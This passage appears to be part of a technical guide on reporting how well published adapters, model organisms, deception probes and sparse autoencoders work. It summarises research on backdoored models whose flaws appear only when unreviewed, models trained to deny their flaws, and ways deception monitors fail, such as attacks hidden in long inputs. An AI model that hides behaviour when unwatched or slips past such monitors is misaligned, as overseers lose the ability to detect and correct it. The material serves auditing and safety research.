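The researchers attribute the damage to the mismatch, but they never tested the adapter on Llama 3. The adapter's norm was 46.1, almost three times that of the largest adapter they kept, and a change that large might have hurt maths performance on its own base model too. Separating the two explanations would require running the adapter alone on both models and comparing each result with the same model unmodified. The practical advice is the same either way, but the experiment is weaker evidence about wrong versions in general than the 23.4-point loss suggests.

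An adapter's strength matters even if it passes the check. When the researchers halved all four weight changes before merging them, maths accuracy was 0.705, almost the same as without any adapters. A publisher should therefore state the strength at which the adapter was tested and whether it was tested alone or with others.

### Why a short comparison missed it

Many users would test an adapter by trying a few prompts with and without it. Aharon and colleagues did this systematically with ten short prompts. For each one, they compared the two models' next-token probabilities, checked whether both models ranked the same token first, and measured how similar the models' 32-token replies were.

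The test easily identified the near-zero adapter, because the base model behaved identically with and without it. It didn't identify the Llama 3 adapter. The top token was the same with and without that adapter for eight of the ten prompts, and the replies had a similarity of 0.75, where 1 means identical. The maths adapter, which had passed both checks, changed the output more on all three measures. The top token was the same for only six prompts, and the replies had a similarity of 0.67.

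Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same architecture and, according to the researchers, share most of their training, so the wrong adapter still produces coherent text. A small error in any step of a long maths problem can spoil the answer, but a 32-token reply would rarely show such an error. The comparison measures only how much an adapter changes the output. A useful adapter is supposed to change it, so no threshold on these measures would have rejected the Llama 3 adapter and kept the maths one.

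The configuration file revealed the problem immediately because it records the adapter's origin, which doesn't depend on how the adapter behaves. But this check works only if the publisher entered the origin accurately. Someone who wanted to pass off a Llama 3 adapter as one for Llama 3.1 could edit the entry in seconds, and the ten prompts would not have exposed the change.

### What a pass leaves open

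An adapter can pass both checks and still be useless. Aharon and colleagues tested each of their four accepted adapters on its own. The code adapter's maths score comes from the first step of a merge, when no other adapter was present.

| Adapter | Norm | Result on its own task, without → with the adapter | Maths accuracy (0.707 without an adapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 16.62 | Competition problems: 0.154 → 0.164 | 0.660 |
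| Code | 1.73 | Programming: 0.628 → 0.598 | 0.685 |
| General language | 1.07 | Avoiding common falsehoods: 0.531 → 0.557 | 0.654 |
| Medical | 1.55 | Not tested | 0.723 |

None of the four adapters clearly had its intended effect. The researchers count the maths adapter as a success, but with it the model solved only five more of the 500 competition problems. That is a gain of 1 percentage point, which is smaller than the standard error of 1.6 points. The adapter also made the model worse at the easier problems in GSM8K. The general language adapter had the smallest norm but reduced GSM8K performance slightly more than the maths adapter did, so above the threshold the norm does not indicate the size of an adapter's effect.

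Hidden harmful behaviour is harder to rule out. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter with a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, could pass both checks. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show how well such behaviour can be hidden. They used LoRA to train five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a flaw that appears only when the system prompt suggests that nobody will review the replies. When it does, one of the models stops warning users about obvious dangers. They also trained a control without the flaw for each flawed model.

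One test used ten methods to get the models to reveal the flaws, such as starting the model's reply with words that invite a confession. With 100 replies per method and model, the flawed models revealed the flaws no more often than the controls did. A user who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to do better with a handful of prompts.

Kane and colleagues did find a way to tell the models apart. They trained each one a little further on open examples of the suspected flaw, but updated only a small, random share of its weights. When they updated 5% of the weights, every flawed model learned the behaviour faster than its control. An auditor could try this on a suspicious adapter, but would need to guess the flaw first. Without a control model, the auditor can compare how readily the same model learns the suspected flaw with how readily it learns unrelated behaviours. The researchers didn't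 test whether the method beats others in a realistic audit.

### Testing an adapter alone

If the publisher never tested the adapter, the user can't make up for it. A useful record gives the base model's scores with and without the adapter on the adapter's intended task, from the same test run, along with the number of test questions. Published scores for the base model are a poor substitute, because small differences in the test can change the score more than the adapter does. In Aharon and colleagues' work, Llama 3.1 without any adapter scored 0.707 on GSM8K, but 0.814 with another prompt on the first 500 questions. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.043 on HumanEval, far below its published score of about 0.30, because the test software didn't use the model's chat template. Updating the software apparently changed the score for the four merged adapters from 0.603 to 0.615.

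The record should also cover performance on tasks the adapter was not designed for. One Mistral adapter, which its publisher had trained to call functions in home-automation software, passed both checks but lowered maths accuracy from 0.498 to 0.365. This drop may not matter to someone who uses the adapter only for home automation, but it matters a great deal to anyone who plans to merge it with other adapters or use the model as a general assistant.

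A reasonable minimum would be the tests that Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* applies to public model organisms. They measure general knowledge, instruction following, prediction of ordinary web text, and how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The publisher also needs to test harmful requests, since a model that no longer refuses anything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. The publisher should report both refusal rates next to the base model's.

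These comparisons are easy while the adapter is a separate file, because users can switch it off in Hugging Face's software and run the same prompts on the base model. Once a publisher has merged the adapter into the base model's weights, users have to find the original model themselves to make the comparison.

### Documenting a model organism

A model organism's adapter is meant to produce a flaw, so its record has to show that the flaw is there. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 such models, made by training LoRA adapters for Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 flaws and has learned not to admit to it. Some flaws, such as constant flattery, appear in almost any conversation, but others appear only in particular situations. One model gives ordinary feedback to most people but only praise to researchers from Anthropic, so a user who doesn't know the trigger could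 talk to it for hours and conclude that the adapter doesn't work.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured each flaw in 50 scenarios designed to bring it out. A language model scored the replies on a ten-point scale, and the researchers reported the share that scored at least 5. They tested Llama without an adapter in the same way, and all 56 models showed their flaw more than it did. For a second set of models, based on Qwen3-14B, they reported the average score instead.

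A publisher should give both the average score and the percentage of replies that show the flaw, because two models can have the same average but show the flaw at different rates. If half of a model's replies score 9 and the other half score 1, the average is 5 and the flaw appears in 50% of replies. If every reply scores 5, the average is the same but the flaw appears in 100% of replies. Measuring how often the flaw appears in ordinary use requires a separate test on everyday prompts.

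Showing a flaw more often than the base model is also a weak standard. Kane and colleagues wanted to use 13 of the Qwen models and set stricter criteria in advance. A model had to show its flaw in more than half of its replies to trigger prompts, and the researchers had to be confident that it did so at least 20 percentage points more often than unmodified Qwen. Seven passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, to agree with their mistakes and to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Someone who tested an auditing method on these six might conclude that the method was bad when there was little to find.

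The record should also include the training method, since it affects how easy the flaw is to discover. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent various auditing tools, and it identified the flaw in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the flaw from invented documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The rate was 22.2% on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. An auditing tool can therefore look more or less effective depending on which of these models its developer picked.

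Training can also add unintended flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations and found that in 20.3% of them the model had continued past its own reply and invented the user's next message. Almost all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger training against confessing. The cause was an error in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples ended with a user's message instead of the assistant's. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of flagged replies in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

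They also checked three retrained models for other side effects. The models kept, on average, 95.4% of the base model's performance on four instruction-following tests, but they sometimes invented facts or drifted off topic. The documentation is unusually thorough, though most of it is in an appendix. Anyone who downloaded an affected adapter before the correction would need a dated notice on its page, and a way to tell the old file from the new one.

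Arcadia Alignment found more side effects in the Qwen models. In models that had learned their flaw from invented documents, 15.2% of 18,584 replies mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, the fictional AI system and company in those documents. In a sample of 300 of the replies that mentioned them, 41% answered completely unrelated prompts. An auditor could discover the flaw from these mentions without seeing the behaviour, and would then overestimate how well the same method works on a model that was not trained on invented documents.

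In another test, the model that defers to users produced its reasoning in the correct format only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for unmodified Qwen. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, using a new chat template, and that this probably explained the problem. Another commenter thought much of the evidence of damage was weak, since some of the drops in scores would be expected in models trained to behave oddly. The developer's explanation is plausible, but it also means that even a research group testing these models didn't use the template they were trained with. A line about the template at the top of each adapter's page would have prevented the confusion.

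The AuditBench team shares its models through an account called auditing-agents, which lists 154 models and 53 datasets, including many of the training conversations. A user can tell from the name *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep* that the model learned from synthetic documents alone to become increasingly peppy during a conversation, but not which version of Llama it uses, because "llama_70b" fits several. The file list for this adapter shows that the team replaced the weights and the configuration file about a month after the last change to the README, so a user can't assume that any test results on the page belong to the current weights.

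## Reporting how well a probe works

A probe returns only a number, so its user has to rely on the publisher's tests to know what the number means, whereas someone trying out an adapter can at least read the model's replies.

### How a probe turns text into a decision

A linear probe scores an activation *h* as *w·h + b*, where the weights *w* are chosen to separate examples that have a property from those that don't. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two common ways to find these weights. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until they separate the two groups as well as possible. The difference-of-means method needs no fitting, because its weights are the average activation of one group minus the average of the other.

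A prompt has many tokens, so the publisher also needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest probe tested in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores. Other probes use only the last token, or learn which tokens should count for more. The probe then flags the prompt if the combined score is above a threshold.

Suppose *w* is (2, −1), *b* is −1 and the threshold is 1.2. A prompt with two tokens, whose activations are (2, 1) and (1, 0), gets token scores of 2 and 1. A probe that averages the token scores gets 1.5 and flags the prompt, but a probe with the same weights and threshold that uses only the last token gets 1 and doesn't flag it.

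### Why a high AUC is not enough

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that a probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other cases it flags. With a higher threshold, the probe raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases.

The AUC (often written AUROC) combines the two rates across all thresholds, but a user runs the probe at only one, usually strict enough to keep false alarms rare. Bajwa and Poesio's results show how much this matters. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise high-stakes situations, such as a dam that may be about to fail, and tested the probes on invented prompts like those used in training and on real conversations with a chatbot. "Caught" is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

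| Probe | Invented prompts: AUC | Caught | Real conversations: AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, learned token weights | 0.996 | 94.4% | 0.755 | 7.3% |
| Logistic regression, average of tokens | 0.993 | 86.2% | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.968 | 68.4% | 0.686 | 5.5% |
| Difference of means, average of tokens | 0.962 | 39.8% | 0.737 | 2.3% |

On the invented prompts, the last two probes have almost the same AUC, but one catches far more cases than the other. On real conversations, the probe with the highest AUC catches fewer cases than two of the others. None of the four would be much use as a monitor there, and that isn't obvious from an AUC of 0.77.

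Even these rates depend on the user finding the threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms, which requires harmless examples from the same source. Publishers often set the threshold on other data, and small differences in method can change the result a lot. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by following the code where it appeared to differ from the paper. The original paper describes averaging the token scores in each reply and choosing a threshold that 1% of harmless replies exceed, but the code pooled the tokens from all the replies and chose a threshold that 1% of *tokens* exceed. When Cooney and colleagues followed the paper, the true positive rate on a set of role-play scenarios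 fell from 96% to 73.2%, though the AUC would have been the same with either method.

Researchers call this step *calibrating* the threshold. The word has a second meaning when the publisher has converted a probe's scores into probabilities. Such a probe is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the cases it gives a 90% probability contain what it is meant to detect.

### Rare cases and small test sets

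False alarms can greatly outnumber real cases even if the probe is good. Suppose a probe catches 95% of real cases with a false positive rate of 1%, and a company runs it on a million exchanges, of which 100 are real cases. The probe flags 95 of the 100, but also 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only about one flag in 106 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

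A probe's calibrated probabilities will also be too high if real cases are rarer in use than in the publisher's tests. If half the test cases were real, an output of 90% means that real cases get this score nine times as often as others. When only one exchange in 10,000 is a real case, the same output means a probability of about 0.09%. The publisher can't know how common real cases will be for each user, but users can do this calculation themselves if they have both error rates.

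A low false positive rate is hard to measure. If a probe raises no false alarms on 100 harmless cases, its true rate could still be about 3%. A probe with a 3% rate would raise no false alarms on 100 such cases 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the test rules out only rates of about 3% or higher with 95% confidence. On the company's million exchanges, a 3% rate would mean about 30,000 false alarms.

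As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate after a test with no false alarms is 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 independent harmless cases with no false alarms. Testing 30,000 variations on ten prompts would not be enough, because it gives little evidence about how the probe responds to other prompts.

Bajwa and Poesio sensibly omit the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives. The same caution applies when there are few positives. One of their deception tests has 27 deceptive examples, and a probe that detected all of them could still have a true positive rate as low as 90% on new examples.

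### Tests on data from other sources

Many publishers test a probe on a held-out part of their dataset. This is necessary, but it shows only that the probe works on data similar to its training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a probe can do on different data, using ten deception datasets and Gemma 2 9B. When they trained a probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. They also trained a probe with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, which uses simple facts that the model states when instructed to be honest or deceptive. Its average AUC on the ten datasets was 0.689. On one of them it was 0.374, which means that honest replies tended to score higher than deceptive ones.

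The researchers then tried other wordings of the instructions. When they picked the best deception-specific wording for each dataset after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797. The single probe they picked using separate data averaged 0.721, which is the better guide for a user who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect. In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the wording explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, so a publisher should quote the training prompts in full. Layer choice explained only 2.7%, but the researchers tried only three layers, all in the middle or later part of the model.

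A probe can also score well on new data by detecting something that merely accompanies deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personas, such as a flat-earther, that give false answers to factual questions. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe of the type used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues separated these answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones with an AUC of 0.862. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and no true answer did, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the persona prompt, the AUC fell to 0.438.

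Another test used a prompt requesting the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. It compared the true reply "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, with the false reply "[11]", which follows it. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUC below 0.4 on such examples, which suggests that those probes partly detect disobedience. The remaining probe had an AUC of 0.956 on these examples but 0.000 in a test where a persona privately held a false belief.

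The researchers' own probe scored 1.000 on all three of their tests of this kind, though they had designed its training data to break these links. They expect more such links exist. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but had an AUC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

Most deception tests use models told to lie. Cooney and colleagues instead trained 13 models to keep a secret, such as an assumption that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. They fitted a new Apollo-style probe to each model. Compared with prompted lies, the median AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest replies the probe doesn't flag, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. The scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but the published threshold did little better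 than guessing. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but could be useful as one of several tools in an audit.

### Longer inputs

A probe that works on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes on short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also tested the probes on very long prompts, made by combining harmful requests with large amounts of code. The probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones.

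This happens because the scores are averaged. If 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the code would score alone.

A probe can instead use the highest score in the text, but a longer text then has more chances to set off a false alarm. One version, which takes the peak of a running average, missed 1.73% of long attacks. But it flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security and 13.55% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% of those prompts for the plain average. The researchers' preferred version, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. A publisher should therefore report both error rates for each range of text lengths. Otherwise, a probe may look good because the table omits the rate that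 got worse.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using a single figure that combines the error rates and weights the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. This weighting suits a product with very many harmless users. Someone who uses a probe to select a few hundred transcripts for human review might prefer the opposite weighting, but can apply it only if the publisher reports each error rate separately.

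### Simpler explanations for a good score

A classifier that reads only the text is the most useful comparison. Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect the attacks, and its combined error was 2.04%, against 2.64% for their preferred probe, but Flash cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Using Flash only for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars are wide.

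Publishers can also try a simpler text classifier, such as one based on word counts. If it separates their honest and deceptive examples as well as the probe does, the test is not evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

Complicated probes also need to be compared with a plain one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes that read SAE features with five standard methods on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. The study used validation data to choose a method for each task, then measured that method's AUC on separate test data. With enough balanced training data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 tasks, and including it as an option slightly lowered the average AUC. Including it also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or unbalanced, and plain logistic regression coped better with changed inputs.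 Choosing methods by their test results could have made the SAE probes look better than they were, because an extra method gives an extra chance of a lucky result.

A *control task* checks how well a probe could do by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which might memorise that "walk" is a verb. To check for this, the researcher gives each word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains a second probe on these tags. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) defines *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real tags and 95% on the random ones would have a selectivity of only two percentage points, so its 97% would be weak evidence about the model.

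Deception probes usually classify whole replies, so the control needs adapting. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well just from the position of an activation, so the researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUC than the controls, by an average of 0.284 on a Llama 3.1 model and 0.263 on a Qwen 2.5 model. The publisher of a deception probe could similarly shuffle labels within each scenario, to check that the probe detects more than the scenario.

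Some researchers dispute that control tasks measure only the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these tasks reward memorising and look little like real language, since a word such as "love" would always have the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. Selectivity is still worth reporting, but low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe is bad.

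A random model is a useful baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones using an untrained model, because different words produce different activations even in a random model. According to the paper, such checks take little compute, and 20 random controls are enough for a basic test. If the probe on the trained model beats all 20, the chance of this happening by luck is at most 1 in 21.

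### Causal claims

Good test scores show that an activation contains information about deception, but not that the model uses that information when it replies. If the publisher claims that a probe identifies the cause of deception, the record must include an experiment that changes the activations.

Bajwa and Poesio added each probe's direction to the model's activations to see whether this produced the behaviour. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression probes were best at detection on new data, but adding the difference-of-means direction had the larger effect on the model. Adding a deception direction made the model more likely to judge an honest transcript deceptive, but hardly changed how deceptive its own replies were. Anyone claiming that a direction "controls deception" should therefore state how they measured the effect.

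Another common experiment is to remove a direction and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, the model may still hold the same information in other directions, so the experiment does not test whether the behaviour depends on that information (*Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test*, 2026). Training a new probe after the removal is one way to check whether the information is still there.

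### What the labels mean

All these results depend on correct labels, and researchers disagree about what makes a deception label correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as *strategic* deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may only be responding by reflex. A model told to play a secret service agent hiding a security breach may be writing fiction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added stage directions to its lie. Instructions may also change what a model takes to be true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get it to stop claiming to be Qwen, so the claim may not have been a lie.

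Labelling lies instead of deception avoids the question of motive, but definitions of a lie still differ. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Von Klinski and colleagues include any statement that contradicts what the model consistently says when acting as an ordinary assistant. They include statements made while playing a role, because the user gets the same false information either way. The flat-earther's answers are always lies under the second definition, but not necessarily under the first. A probe that follows the second definition might suit a news service, but would raise constant false alarms on a site for writing fiction.

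Checking what a model believes also has drawbacks. Cooney and colleagues used only lies for which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. This makes the labels more convincing but leaves out lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal. It also favours detectors that read the reasoning, as the researchers acknowledge. A language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, compared with 0.52 for the probe.

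Some labels are wrong under any definition. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in part of Liars' Bench, a widely used set of honest and lying replies. In that part, a reply counts as a lie if the model being tested gives a wrong answer under pressure to a question it otherwise gets right. The checker flagged 13% of the honest labels and 34% of the lying ones as incorrect, mostly because the questions' official answers seemed wrong. The checker also makes mistakes, but if every flagged label were wrong, a perfect probe would appear to catch only 66% of lies and raise false alarms on 13% of honest replies.

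The publisher can't settle these disputes but can state the rule it used to label the data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this well for its main training data, where a reply counts as a lie if the researchers instructed the model to deceive and it answered incorrectly on a statement it otherwise answers correctly. A user can see that this rule covers lying on instruction but not, for example, flattery.

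### Fields for a probe's record

These fields come on top of the base model, the files and the attachment settings.

| Field | What the publisher should state |
|---|---|
| Property | The exact labelling rule, who or what applied it, and the share of labels that a second check disputed |
| Training data | Sources, numbers of positive and negative examples, and the full text of any instructions to the model |
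| Selection | How many layers, methods and random starting points the publisher tried, and which data decided between them |
| Score | The formula, which tokens it covers and how it combines them |
| Threshold | Its value, the data and code used to set it, and the intended false positive rate |
| Results | For each test set: its source, the numbers of positives and negatives, the AUC, and both error rates at the published threshold, with 95% confidence intervals |
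| Changed conditions | The same results for other sources, other kinds of the behaviour and longer inputs, or "not tested" |
| Comparisons | Results for a text-only classifier, a plain linear probe, shuffled labels and a random model on the same test data |
| Causal evidence | What the publisher changed in the activations and which behaviour they measured, or "none" |
| Worked example | One input with its expected score and decision |

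## Reporting how well a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so the publisher of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) cannot check it against known answers, as the publisher of a probe can with labelled examples. Publishers usually report how accurately the SAE rebuilds activations and how few features it needs to do so. These figures are easy to compute, but an SAE can do well on them without having found the features the model uses.

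### The usual figures

*L0* is the average number of active features per token. If 40, 50 and 60 features are active on three tokens, L0 is 50.

*Explained variance* measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals:

1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

Here *x* is an activation, *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of it and *x̄* is the average activation. An SAE that reconstructs every activation exactly has an explained variance of 1, and one that always outputs the average has an explained variance of 0. Suppose the activations are single numbers, 1 and 3, and the SAE returns 1.5 and 2.5. The average squared error is 0.25 and the variance is 1, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75.

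*Dead features* are those that never become active. The number a publisher finds depends on how much text it tests. A feature that responds to one token in ten million has an 82% chance of staying inactive in a test on two million tokens, so readers need the number of tokens to interpret the count.

*Loss recovered* measures how well the language model still works when it continues from the rebuilt activations. The loss is the model's error in predicting the next token, and the zeroed loss is its error when zeros replace the activations:

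(zeroed loss − SAE loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss)

If the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.2 and the loss with the activations zeroed is 10, the SAE recovers 7.8/8, or 97.5%, of the loss. Despite this high percentage, the loss rose by 0.2, which is a 22% rise in perplexity if loss is measured in nats, as is usual. The percentage is high partly because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. If the zeroed loss were 4, the same SAE would recover only 90%. A publisher should therefore report all three losses as well as the percentage.

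Reconstruction figures mean little without L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large SAE with one active feature per token could in theory reconstruct its input perfectly without explaining anything.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They made artificial activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known features, some of which were far more common than others. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

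When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other methods recovered almost none. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the setup, and real activations may not consist of such features. Even so, a publisher can't infer from an explained variance of 71% that the SAE has found most of what is in the activations.

The amount of training data also affects reconstruction and features differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with otherwise identical ones trained on 500 million. Training on 5 million was enough to come close to the full-data SAEs in reconstruction. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, however, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million activations closely matched those of the full-data SAE, rising to 29% with 50 million.

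The record should include the number of training activations. A publisher who makes claims about particular features should also train a second SAE from a different random seed and report how many of the features reappear. Yeung retrained an SAE for GPT-2 and found 23.0% overlap, which suggests that many features may not reappear.

### SAEBench and its noise

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they thought researchers relied too much on reconstruction and L0. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types and tested them on eight measures. The right-hand column of the table gives the smallest difference between two scores that is unlikely to be measurement noise if the publisher runs each test once. These figures come from a later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026).

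| Measure | What it tests | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well | Not in the noise table |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written label predicts when a feature is active | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | Whether a single feature identifies a known concept | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features can move Paris to Japan but leave its language French | 0.004 |
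| Feature absorption | Whether a feature has arbitrary gaps, such as a "starts with S" feature that ignores some S-words | Not audited |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else | Not audited |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing 10 features corrects a biased classifier | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing 50 features for one category leaves other categories alone | 0.083 |

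The measures often disagreed. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, did best on five of the eight measures but were slightly worse than some other types at reconstruction. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability scores but made absorption worse. Karvonen and colleagues advise against a combined score because any weighting would be arbitrary. A publisher should report the measures separately, and users should look at the one closest to their intended use.

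Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its tests. To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times with different random seeds on the same Google SAE. For TPP with 50 features, the smallest reliable difference was almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

TPP and SCR have more serious problems than noisy scores. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and constructed a perfect one from the true features. At SCR's standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35. TPP scores had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's features matched the true ones. On a real model, both scores fell during training when the test removed 500 features, as if training made the SAE worse. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

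The other tests did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven were reconstruction figures. On several other scores, including sparse probing with one feature, a different variant did best for each seed. Anyone claiming that a new SAE is better than an existing type therefore needs to train both from several seeds. Repeating the test on a single pair reduces measurement noise but doesn't account for variation between training runs.

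The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. RAVEL's main score hardly varied between runs, yet SAEs with random parts do about as well on it as fully trained ones.

### Random baselines

That result comes from Korznikov and colleagues' second experiment, which used activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They set either the weights that activate the features or the weights that rebuild the activation to random values, froze them, and trained the rest. In a third version, the rebuilding weights could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

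These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72. Their reconstructions had an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAEs.

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction unrelated to that starting point, so it can learn a good deal. The experiment means that an interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence unless the reader also knows what a partly random SAE scores, though it doesn't prove that trained SAEs learn nothing useful. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so even a small publisher can usually train one baseline.

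In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. A language model then wrote labels for 100 features per SAE and tried to use the labels to recognise the tokens that activate each feature. In many settings, its scores were similar for trained and random models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models.

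In a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method wasn't simply broken. A model with random weights still responds consistently to the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for "cat", and the label "the word cat" will be correct even though the model has learned nothing about cats. Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers.

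A publisher who cites interpretability scores as evidence of what a model has learned should run the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. Reporting how many features respond to only one token would also help.

### How stable the label scores are

Feature labels are separate artifacts from the SAE, usually written by a language model, and they can be wrong even if the SAE is good. In the standard procedure, an *explainer* model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label. A *scorer* model then uses the label to predict where the feature activates in other passages.

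The mix of passages in a test affects what counts as a good score. In SAEBench, GPT-4o mini judges 14 passages per feature, ten random and four that activate the feature. If none of the random passages happens to activate it, a scorer that always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time. The Google SAE in Chanin's audit averaged 0.839, which is less impressive against a baseline of 0.71 than against one of 0.5.

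Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such scores depend on the procedure. They kept the SAE fixed and changed one thing at a time: the source of the test passages, the random draw of passages, the explainer model, or the wording of the label. For each change they calculated the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

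ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

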